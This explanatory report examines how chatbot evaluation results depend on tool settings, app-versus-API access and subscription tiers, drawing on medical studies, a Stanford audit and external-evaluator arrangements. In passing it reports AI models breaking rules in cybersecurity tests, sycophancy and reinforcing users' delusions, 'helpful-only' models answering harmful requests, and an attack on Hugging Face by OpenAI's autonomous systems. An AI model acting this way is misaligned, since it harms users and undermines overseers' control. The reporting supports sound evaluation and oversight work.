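A hospital may prefer a model that runs on its own computers, because patient data then stay on site. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, GPT-OSS and Apertus, with two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They wrote 20 questions that a patient might ask after hip, knee, shoulder or spine surgery, then entered them on the companies' websites for the commercial models and on the hospital's own system for the local ones.

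Two orthopaedic surgeons and two residents graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They used 15 criteria from QUEST, a framework that covers accuracy, reasoning, clarity, safety and trust. The researchers converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them.

| Model | Where it ran | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Company website | 0.949 |
| GPT-5 | Company website | 0.937 |
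| GPT-OSS | Hospital | 0.873 |
| Apertus | Hospital | 0.693 |

At least one grader found harmful content in 9 of Apertus's 20 answers. The gap between the two commercial models was not statistically significant.

The local models had no web access, so turning tools off for the commercial models makes the comparison more even. If GPT-5 had searched, its lead of 0.064 over GPT-OSS could have come from the search engine. Lanter and colleagues don't give this as their reason. They write that web browsing and other tools were "not enabled", and explain that they used the default chat interface without manually activating browsing or research modes. GPT-5 and Claude may still have been able to search.

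Even with equal tools, the test only partly answers the hospital's question, because neither local model was connected to a hospital's own clinical protocols. The ability to make that connection is one attraction of a local model.

### Disabled, not activated and left at default

Researchers describe their tool settings in ways that sound alike but leave the model with different tools.

| Setting | What the researcher does | Can the model still search? |
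|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Switches off a control that removes search | No, provided the control works |
| Not activated | Leaves an optional search button or mode alone | Yes, if the app can search automatically |
| Left at default | Uses the app as the company supplies it | Yes, if the app normally includes search |

Disabling search removes it from the tools that the model can request. Leaving a search button unpressed may not, because the button may only trigger an immediate search, leaving the model able to search at other times. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) notes that most consumer assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, have web search on by default. In that paper's tests on the rules for shipping dangerous goods, search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score on one set of questions from 32.2% to 81.9%. A search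 that researchers don't notice could therefore change a result substantially.

Qin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, had five chatbots each write 60 exam questions about a diabetic eye disease. They report that web search and code interpreters "were not proactively enabled". This means the researchers didn't turn the tools on themselves, but a chatbot that searches automatically could still have searched the web.

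Telling a model not to search doesn't remove its search tool. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026) tested three chatbots on 100 textbook cases. They disabled browsing where the website had a control for it, and added an instruction not to search where they couldn't confirm that browsing was fully off. Models often follow such instructions, but AISI's cybersecurity tests show that they sometimes break rules.

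A model that can search may hardly do so. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (2026), six models could search while deciding whether insurance should cover a cancer drug. They already had the relevant guideline, and none searched in more than 3.2% of cases. For the OpenAI models, the tool description still added about 4,500 tokens to each case. Readers therefore need to know both whether a model could search and how often it did.

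### Two chatbots with retrieval and two without

For *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (2026), Qin, Shao and colleagues put 108 questions about heart failure to four chatbots in August 2025. They tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek with browsing "disabled or unavailable", but left Perplexity and Copilot in their default modes, which retrieve web pages.

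Two reviewers checked all 432 answers against a US heart failure guideline and other clinical evidence. They counted an answer as containing a hallucination if at least one medically meaningful statement was unsupported, misleading or inconsistent with the guideline.

| Chatbot | Web retrieval | Answers with a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disabled or unavailable | 6 of 108 | 5.6% |
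| ChatGPT | Disabled or unavailable | 8 of 108 | 7.4% |
| Copilot | On by default | 10 of 108 | 9.3% |
| Perplexity | On by default | 16 of 108 | 14.8% |

Together, the chatbots with retrieval hallucinated in 26 of 216 answers (12.0%), compared with 14 of 216 (6.5%) for those without it. No chatbot appears in both conditions, so the study can't separate the effect of retrieval from other differences between the products. Perplexity accounts for most of the gap. Copilot had only two more answers with hallucinations than ChatGPT, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

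The quality scores don't follow the retrieval setting either. On EQIP, which rates the clarity and completeness of patient information on a 100-point scale, Copilot scored 64.4 on questions about managing heart failure, close to DeepSeek's 65.4. Perplexity scored 55.0, the lowest of the four. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences solely to the underlying language models.

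They also adapted a second quality scale, DISCERN, by dropping items about sources that they could not assess reliably in chatbot answers. A chatbot therefore earned little or no credit on that scale for linking to a good guideline, which is one possible benefit of retrieval.

### Comparing products instead of models

Alalman, Scheyerer and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about this problem in *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*. They asked five systems 26 questions drawn from a German guideline on when to replace an arthritic hip. Three orthopaedic surgeons agreed on a score from 1 to 4 for how well each of the 130 answers matched the guideline.

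| System | Mean accuracy (out of 4) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.69 |
| GPT-4 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.27 |
| Gemini Advanced | 3.08 |
| Consensus Premium | 2.54 |

The researchers used the websites' default settings "without user-activated plugins or third-party tools". They collected the answers between November 2024 and February 2025, months after ChatGPT's original plugin store had closed, so excluding plugins removed very little from ChatGPT. These settings also left built-in retrieval on. Consensus answers questions from research papers that it retrieves and cites, and Gemini may have drawn on web pages.

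Alalman and colleagues rightly call their study a comparison of "product configurations", because they can't separate the model's effect from the effects of each product's retrieval, citation and interface rules. Consensus's answers averaged 32 words, compared with 78 for GPT-4o, so they had less room to cover a recommendation. A fair summary of international research may also differ from one German guideline. Consensus's low score therefore doesn't show that its underlying model contained less knowledge about hips.

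A surgeon choosing between subscriptions could still have used these results in early 2025. They are much less useful now because the companies have retired or replaced several of the versions.

### What the researchers could not see or fix

Turning off search controls only one part of a chat app. In these studies, researchers also had little or no control over four others:

1. **The model build.** A website shows a label such as "ChatGPT-5.5-thinking", which doesn't identify the exact version behind it. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* (2026) treats such names only as display labels. Alalman and colleagues collected answers over about 15 weeks, during which a company could have updated its model without notice.
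2. **Routing.** A company may send different requests to different models or settings. Ulutaş and Pekmezci could not see whether this happened.
3. **The system prompt.** The researchers could neither read nor change it, although it can affect the length, tone and caution of an answer.
4. **Sampling settings.** These include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Ulutaş and Pekmezci had originally stated that they set the temperature to 0, but withdrew the statement because their records could not confirm it.

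Randomness matters more when researchers ask each question only once, as they did in the heart failure and hip studies. A second run could have produced different answers even if the company had changed nothing.

Researchers using the API can often keep the model version and tools constant, but their results may not apply to the app. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that accuracy differed between the API and the app.

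### What the CHART guideline covers

Readers can't judge a chatbot study unless its authors describe how they tested the chatbot. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for this, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. They had reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. After 531 people had rated possible items, a panel of 48 agreed on a list of 12 items with 39 subitems.

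Authors who follow CHART give the model's name, version and release date, and say whether it is open or proprietary. They report how they accessed it, the date and city of each query, and whether they started separate chat sessions. They also include their prompts and the chatbot's full answers, define what counts as a correct answer, and say whether the graders knew which chatbot they were grading.

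No item in the CHART checklist mentions browsing, plugins or tools. The closest one requires a description of the data and parameters of a "tuned model", CHART's term for a model adapted without retraining, for example by adding retrieval. An author could read this as covering web search, but someone testing ordinary ChatGPT would more naturally call it a base model accessed through a website. They could then complete the whole checklist without reporting whether ChatGPT had searched the web.

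Some authors report more than the checklist requires. Qin and colleagues recorded the retrieval status of each heart failure chatbot. Huo and colleagues planned to review developments every six months until 2026, and could therefore add an item on tools to the checklist. The most useful details to report would be which tools the model could call, how the researchers checked this, and how often it called them.

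### Testing the product that patients use

Few patients are likely to turn search off before asking about their symptoms. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* quotes researchers who found problems in 49.6% of chatbot answers and write that most interactions come from "non-experts using chatbots like search engines". If the app normally searches, a test without search evaluates a version that most patients don't use. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* (2026) instead examines the first answer an ordinary user would get to a question about shingles.

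This objection is strongest when researchers choose the app for its realism and then remove some of its features. The radiation oncology researchers used official websites to reflect typical clinical use, but disabled browsing and memory. Ulutaş and Pekmezci also chose consumer websites because clinicians use them directly. Both teams gave up some of the control an API offers without testing the app as people normally use it.

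To study the advice patients get, researchers should leave the app at its default settings and record the date, any searches the app runs and the type of account, since free and paid users may get different versions. Results from tests with tools switched off still have some value for patients, because even an app with search answers some questions without searching.

### The same models with search on and off

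A tool-free test would still be a good guide to the default product if search made little difference to medical answers. Two studies from 2026 tested the effect of search on the same models and got very different results. All figures are percentages, but the studies scored answers differently.

| Study | Model | Search off | Search on | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer questions | GPT-5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | −1.0 |
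| Pancreatic cancer questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8 | 63.9 | −2.9 |
| Brain and spine imaging guidelines | o3 | 56.7 | 85.0 | +28.3 |
| Brain and spine imaging guidelines | Mistral Large | 55.0 | 73.3 | +18.3 |
| Brain and spine imaging guidelines | DeepSeek R1 | 58.3 | 65.0 | +6.7 |

The pancreatic cancer results come from *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026), which used real questions from a patient helpline. Cancer specialists in training wrote the marking criteria, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The researchers tested search on the 40 questions whose criteria called for references, a choice that should have favoured search. The models used search on more than 80% of these questions, but neither score improved.

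Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes left out important information when they searched. When asked about clinical trials, one model explained the trial phases only when search was off. Neither drop in score was statistically significant, but 40 questions may have been too few to detect a modest gain or loss.

For *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which US and non-US guidelines recommend different scans. Each model answered every case twice, once told to follow the US guideline and once the non-US one, for 60 answers per model. Without search, o3 followed the US guideline correctly in 23 of 30 cases and the non-US one in 11. With search, those numbers rose to 27 and 24.

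Search may not account for all of these gains, because the researchers tested the models without search through the API and with search on the companies' websites. But o3 improved much more on the non-US guidelines, where it had done worse without search, and this suggests that search caused much of the improvement.

The researchers also attached the full guideline as a PDF on the same websites. DeepSeek then scored 90.0%, compared with 65.0% when it had to search, so most of its errors when searching came from failing to find or use the right document. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (2026) cites a smaller gain for DeepSeek-R1 on a more general test of gastroenterology board questions, from 77.1% to 81.5%.

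Search seems to help most when the right answer depends on a particular document the model doesn't remember well. It might therefore help little with the orthopaedic study's general questions about recovery. It could help much more with questions about a national guideline, like those in the hip study, provided the chatbot finds the guideline.

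## The Stanford audit of chat apps against their APIs

Most benchmark scores come from the API, where evaluators have more control than on a chat website, but readers often take those scores to describe the app. In September 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University tested that assumption in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the app, and tried to keep tools off in both.

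### How the audit worked

The audit covered seven systems: GPT 5.3 Instant, GPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash in its Fast and Thinking modes. Between March and May 2026, each system answered questions from nine benchmarks, five times through the app and five times through the API. Six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning. For these, the researchers used 858 questions that an earlier project had picked out of 28,659 as especially informative. The other three test social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with whoever is asking.

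For the apps, a program operated a Chrome browser, chose the model and typed in each question. The researchers tried to remove every difference they could between the two routes:

1. Each run started from a new browser profile, and the program opened a new chat for each question.
2. They switched off memory, chat history and other personal settings.
3. The program sent each question to the apps and the APIs within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one side.
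4. They disabled all tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They couldn't switch off web search in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, in the app and the API alike, with a request not to use it.
5. They converted the apps' answers to plain text and graded both sets with the same software.

The paper contradicts itself on whether each question got a new chat. According to its appendix, the 200 questions on social bias were asked one after another in a single session, so the earlier questions were context for the later ones. This probably made little difference. When the researchers reran those questions with a new chat for each, Claude Haiku scored 83.1%, against 84.0% in the main runs, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7%, against 93.9%.

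### Lower and less consistent scores in the apps

On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven did worse in the app, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The table shows averages across the seven systems for each benchmark. The last column shows how closely the systems' ranking in the apps matched their ranking through the API, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

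| Benchmark | What it tests | API (%) | App (%) | Gap (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 0.96 |
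| WinoGrande | Filling a blank from context | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 | 0.96 |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 | 0.50 |

Across 63 pairs of a system and a benchmark, the API was ahead in 52, the app was ahead in 7, and 4 were tied.

The biggest gaps are on AITA, a test named after a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each item consists of a post where the forum's readers judged the poster to be in the right and a rewritten version where the poster is in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app, the largest gap in the audit. Without AITA, the audit's average gap falls from 3.4 points to about 2.3.

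GPT 5.4 Thinking had the next largest drop. It scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in the app, a loss of 19 points on a test where guessing gets half the questions right. The loss had a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, so the app must have done far worse in some runs than in others. The app may sometimes have skipped the reasoning step, but that probably doesn't account for the whole loss, because GPT 5.4 still scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning switched off.

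The apps were also less consistent. Run-to-run agreement is the chance that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. If a model answers a question correctly in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs agree, so agreement is 60%. Average agreement was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the apps. The accuracy gap explains part of this difference, because runs that are nearly always right nearly always agree.

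The mean rank correlation was 0.52, so the systems' API rankings only partly predicted their app rankings. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API but trailed it by 0.7 points in the app. Close scores may partly explain the low average. On GSM8K, all seven API scores were between 97.9% and 99.1%, and a few lucky answers can reorder systems that close together. On AA-Omniscience, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the two rankings were almost the same. Comparing the rankings from two separate batches of API runs would help show how much chance alone lowers the correlation.

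### The comparison with a new model version

Wang and colleagues compare the gap between the app and the API with the difference between two versions of GPT. Over the nine benchmarks, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored a simple average of 5.0 points lower in the app than through the API. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points. The researchers conclude that moving from the API to the app can lower scores as much as going back a full model version.

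That overstates what they measured. They ran GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off for the version comparison, and the 4.5 points is the average size of the differences, whether scores rose or fell. GPT 5.4 without reasoning scored lower than GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks and 1.3 points lower overall, so going back a version would have slightly improved results on these tests.

In the audit's tests with reasoning left on, GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 89.7% through the API and GPT 5.3 Instant averaged 86.0%, a lead of 3.7 points. In the app, they averaged 84.7% and 83.9%, a lead of 0.8 points. Someone who chose the Thinking model in ChatGPT because of its API scores would have got less than a quarter of the improvement they expected. A good part of the drop in the lead comes from WinoGrande, but even without it, the lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.4.

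### Why an app without tools is still not the API

Neither the chat apps nor the APIs were meant to use tools in the audit, so the gap between them is not a gain from tools. In the notation S(model, tools, harness, budget), the tools term stays at "none" and the harness changes. The model and budget may change too, but outsiders can't check them. Disabling a chat app's tools therefore removes only one of its differences from the API.

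This matters when a researcher compares an app that has search with an API that doesn't. If search adds 5 points in the app, but the app without search scores 3.4 points below the API, the comparison will show a gain of only 1.6 points. The study of brain and spine imaging guidelines had this design. Its 28-point gain for o3 is too large to be explained by an average app gap, but DeepSeek R1's 6.7-point gain is harder to interpret. To measure the tool's effect alone, a researcher has to switch the tool on and off within the same app or API setup.

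Gemini is a partial exception because it could still search. Any searches it made in the app should have helped it on expert knowledge, but Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 53.3% on AA-Omniscience in the app and 63.1% through the API. Hidden searches are therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, though a bad search can spoil a right answer.

### Trying to imitate the app through the API

Evaluators would not need to automate a browser if they could make the API behave like the app by changing a few settings. Wang and colleagues first tried adding the apps' system prompts to the API requests for five of the systems. They used versions that had circulated publicly, which may have been incomplete or out of date.

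Adding the system prompt lowered the APIs' run-to-run agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%, so the prompt may explain much of the apps' inconsistency. It didn't close the accuracy gap, which the researchers say averaged 6.5 points without the prompt and 6.4 with it, ignoring direction. The scores in their appendix give smaller averages, about 3.8 and 4.2 points, but lead to the same conclusion.

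The system prompt changed some scores a lot, in both directions, which the averages don't show. On AITA, it lowered GPT 5.4 Thinking's score from 84.8% to 73.4%, near the app's 75.6%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from the app's 68.1%. On HellaSwag, GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, although the app scored 91.3%. An evaluator who adds a leaked system prompt to make a test more realistic may therefore get results further from the app's.

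The researchers also varied two sampling settings and saw no significant change in accuracy. Changing the reasoning budget made a significant difference in only one of eight tests, where it moved GPT 5.4's score by 2.2 points. These trials used four models and only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the average gaps were small, so reasoning or sampling settings may still have contributed to the much larger losses on AITA and WinoGrande.

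### The layers between the model and the user

Neumann and Singh, in *Caught in the Cascade*, use the term "middle layers" for the steps that change a user's input before it reaches the model, or the model's output before it reaches the user. They argue that audits tend to examine either the model or the finished application and miss what happens in between. A chat app's middle layers can include a system prompt, routing between models, memory, retrieval and safety filters. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, found systematic differences in content moderation between the ChatGPT and Gemini websites and their APIs, which suggests that the filters or instructions about sensitive topics also differ.

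The Stanford researchers could hold some of these layers constant and vary others, but they could not see how the companies' servers handled a request or which exact model they ran. They matched each app to the API model with the closest name and documentation. If a company runs a different variant of the model in its app, part of the 3.4-point difference comes from the model rather than the app around it.

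That uncertainty affects the explanation more than the practical result. A hospital that buys the app after reading an API score for "Claude Haiku 4.5" wants to know whether the score applies to the app. If it doesn't, it matters little to the hospital whether the cause is a filter, a system prompt or another model under the same name.

The result has other limits. The researchers used one subscription plan per company (ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro), and users on other plans may get different models or settings. The benchmarks also look little like ordinary chats. Each ARC prompt, for instance, contains 25 solved examples before the question. The direction of the average gap is better supported than its size, because the 858 general questions were chosen to be informative and a 3-point gap on them need not be 3 points on the full benchmarks.

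The audit also switched memory off, though many users have it on. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), which shares two authors with the audit, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same prompts into their own accounts. When the prompt asked for recommendations of companies, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and the users' apps 35%. Varied recommendations may suit different people, but answers to factual questions also varied. On one medical question with four options, the users' apps between them chose all four. The study deliberately used questions that the API already answered inconsistently, so these results don't show how often personalization changes a factual answer. They do suggest that a clean account may understate how much answers differ between users.

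### Delusion-related chats and pseudo-science ratings

The Stanford audit found that the apps scored lower than the APIs almost everywhere, but two other studies from 2026 found large gaps in both directions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. It opened with one of 14 messages, such as a claim that everyday noises were answering the user's thoughts, and continued for 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages into the ChatGPT website by hand, while a program ran the same test through the API. Two research assistants graded every reply in the resulting 56 conversations for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help.

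In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement starts from real ideas in evolutionary biology and moves to the unsupported claim that ethnic mixing erodes the benefits of genetic cohesion. The ratings in the table below are from February 2026, and the harm scores are from Kirgis and colleagues' conversations. Lower numbers are better in every row.

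| Test | Model | API | App | Which was higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour per turn | GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | API |
| Harmful behaviour per turn | GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | App, slightly |
| Rating of pseudo-science | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 | API |
| Rating of pseudo-science | Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 | App |
| Rating of pseudo-science | GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 | About equal |

The harm score adds up every instance of harmful behavior, each weighted from 1 to 3 for strength, so one reply can score well above 3. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat app, and through the API it also hardly ever suggested getting help. GPT-5 scored worse in the chat app, but the difference is smaller than the statistical uncertainty in either score.

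Harmful behaviour fell by 85% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in tests through the API, but by 69% in the ChatGPT app. The API tests overstated the improvement for ChatGPT's users because GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app.

Grok scored 5.5 in the app and 75 through the API, but the low app score probably reflects a malfunction rather than more sceptical judgement. It is an average of fifteen runs on the website, thirteen of which returned only a 0. The other two returned 40 and 42, and in the run that returned 40, the model then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown.

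Neither study isolates the app's effect as carefully as the Stanford audit does. Kirgis and colleagues list tool access among the possible causes of the gaps they found, and Scarso and colleagues don't report whether the websites could search. Kirgis and colleagues also reached OpenAI's API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model companies. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed by up to 10 points from those of the companies' own APIs, so OpenRouter could account for some of GPT-4o's gap.

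Results can also change over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API, but in October the model under the same API label showed more helpful than harmful behaviour. On the Grok website, Grok 4's average rating of the pseudo-scientific statement rose from 33 to 71 within about two weeks, with no announced change of version, while its API rating stayed at 25. A researcher who tests the app in one month and the API in another can mistake an update for a difference between them, so the Stanford team sent its prompts to both at the same time.

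### What makes chat apps hard to test automatically

Testing the app directly avoids the question of whether an API score carries over, but it is slow. The Stanford team limited itself to 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or triggering their bot detection. At that rate, a single session running nonstop would take about six days to get through the 7,290 prompts each system had to answer in the app. Testing by hand is even slower, which helps explain why Kirgis and colleagues ran only 56 conversations and why clinical studies often ask each question once.

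The automation is also fragile. One app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the program had to type every question. A redesigned page can break the software, and a company's terms of service may forbid automated browsing. The Stanford researchers released their tool with a warning about this. Other teams may therefore be unable to repeat the audit, even though the code is public.

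Kirgis and colleagues want companies to offer an API that reproduces the chat app as closely as possible. OpenAI's "chat-latest" labels come closest, because they point to models used in ChatGPT. The Stanford team tested GPT 5.3 Instant through one of these labels, and the API still scored 2.4 points higher than the app. The label identifies the model, but reproducing the app also requires its system prompt, routing and filters.

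## Which users get which tools

An access tier determines which models and tools someone may use, based on their subscription, developer status or vetting. Someone with a free ChatGPT account may have a weaker model and fewer tools, and an OpenAI employee may have a model that the company hasn't released. Two testers on different tiers can therefore publish different but correct scores for "ChatGPT". The Stanford researchers tested each chat app on only one paid plan.

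### From free accounts to unreleased models

The main tiers look roughly like this at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although the details differ and change often.

| User | What they can use | Who chooses the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | The chat app, with the tightest limits | Mostly the company |
| Subscriber | The same app with higher limits, and sometimes other models | The company, with some choice for the user |
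| API customer | Models offered to developers, the company's own hosted tools, and any tool the developer builds | The developer |
| Approved outside tester | Sometimes unreleased models or models with fewer safeguards | The company and the tester, by agreement |
| Company staff | Unreleased models and internal systems | The company |

In 2023, even paying users had to join a waitlist for ChatGPT's plugins. Companies still often release a tool to some users before others. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025, at first only for paying users in the United States. For a while, Claude could look up the day's news for an American subscriber but not for a free user in Europe.

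Usage limits can change the system partway through a test. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed free ChatGPT users 5 deep research requests a month, Plus subscribers 25 and Pro subscribers 250. Free users got only a lighter version that ran on a smaller model, and ChatGPT moved subscribers to that version once they used up their allowance of the full one. A subscriber who tested deep research at the start and end of the same month could therefore have tested two different systems.

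Limits like these also make large tests impractical in the app. At the 2025 allowances, running BrowseComp's 1,266 questions on one account would have taken about five months on Pro, more than four years on Plus and 21 years on the free plan.

Developers who use the API avoid most of these limits because they pay for what they use, but they don't automatically get everything in the app, such as its memory and system prompt. They can switch on the company's hosted tools, but they have to build and run anything else, such as a search of a hospital's own records. "Claude through the API" may therefore have no tools or dozens of them. An ordinary subscriber can't match what a developer can do with a good custom harness.

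OpenAI's "chat-latest" label covers only paid ChatGPT plans, so a score obtained with it may not apply to people on the free plan.

Access to some models also requires an identity check. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that use its API to provide a government-issued ID to unlock certain advanced models and features. An evaluator who can't pass such a check, or doesn't want to, has to test other models or features.

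Vetted testers can also get a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company gave some outside organisations early versions of GPT-5, and let those working on cybersecurity and biology test models with and without safeguards. It also invited subject experts to try biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. Their results show what the model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards, which an ordinary customer's test would miss.

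### Clinical studies on free and unrecorded plans

Clinical researchers often test whatever account they have. *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions* (Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim, 2026) at least reports which kind they used. The researchers put 79 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through free accounts in Türkiye between 15 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. They kept the default settings, didn't deliberately activate search, and recorded the model names shown on the screen.

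Two thoracic surgeons rated the answers from 1 to 4. The three apps were about equally accurate, with averages between 3.49 and 3.59, but ChatGPT's answers were more complete than Gemini's (3.38 against 2.99). A free account is a sensible choice for a study of patients, many of whom won't pay for a chatbot. The results are less useful to a hospital choosing between paid plans, because a paid plan could come with a different model, different tools or both.

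The researchers asked every question five times, for a total of 395 requests per app over 18 days, or about 22 a day. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, free users could send 10 messages every five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. If a similar limit applied in December, some of the repeated answers could have come from a smaller model than the first ones. ChatGPT took between 6 and 50 seconds to answer, which could reflect searches on some questions, longer reasoning or a busy server.

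The vascular surgery study, *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, used new accounts on five chatbots to ask 22 questions from a Hong Kong internet address in May 2026, but didn't record the accounts' subscription tiers. New accounts are often free, but nobody can now confirm that these were, so a team repeating the study wouldn't know which plan to use.

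The missing records matter most for the comparison between chatbots. Answers from the interface labelled "Grok-4.3" had the highest average scores on two measures of patient information quality. If that account had a better plan than the other four accounts, some of its lead could come from the subscription. The researchers describe the results as a snapshot of particular accounts and warn against applying them to other regions or account types.

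### One model, three scores

Suppose, in an invented example, that 70% of a chatbot's users lack a search tool and would score 50 on a set of tasks. The other 30% have the tool and would score 80. The average user then gets

0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 35 + 24 = 59

The model scores 50 in tests with the tool switched off, which is right for most users but below the average across all users. It scores 80 with the tool on, but only users who have the tool get that performance. The tool adds 30 points for these users but only 9 points to the average.

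The average score can rise without any improvement in the model. If the model scores 50 without search and 80 with it, extending search to 60% of users raises the average to 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A usage limit lowers the average. A user whose allowance covers only a quarter of their tasks gets 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5, even though the company lists search as part of their plan. This assumes that they use the allowance on random tasks. They will do better if they save it for the questions where search helps most.

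A health ministry that wants to know how much the public benefits should use a figure like the 59. Someone worried about misuse should start from the 80, because a determined user can buy a subscription, and then ask whether API customers with their own tools could do more. Calculating the 59 requires knowing how many people have each tool and how often they reach its usage limit. The company has these figures, but outsiders mostly have to guess them.

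### What outside evaluators could see before late 2026

Evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour also need to know about the highest tier, the models and tools that a company's own staff use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. But the risks also depend on how a company uses its models internally. An AI agent that can edit a company's training code has an action tool that customers' copies lack, so a test through the public API can't show how the agent uses it.

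OpenAI's terms from November 2025 gave the company control over what outside assessors could test and publish. By default, assessors got models that were ready for the public, with deeper access when an evaluation required it. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay them, but payment never depended on the result. Its sample contract classed the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so assessors needed written permission to publish them.

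Some evaluators got more access early in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

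Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release is too late. Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working to become an embedded evaluator. The example still supports the argument, because a test shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

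### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

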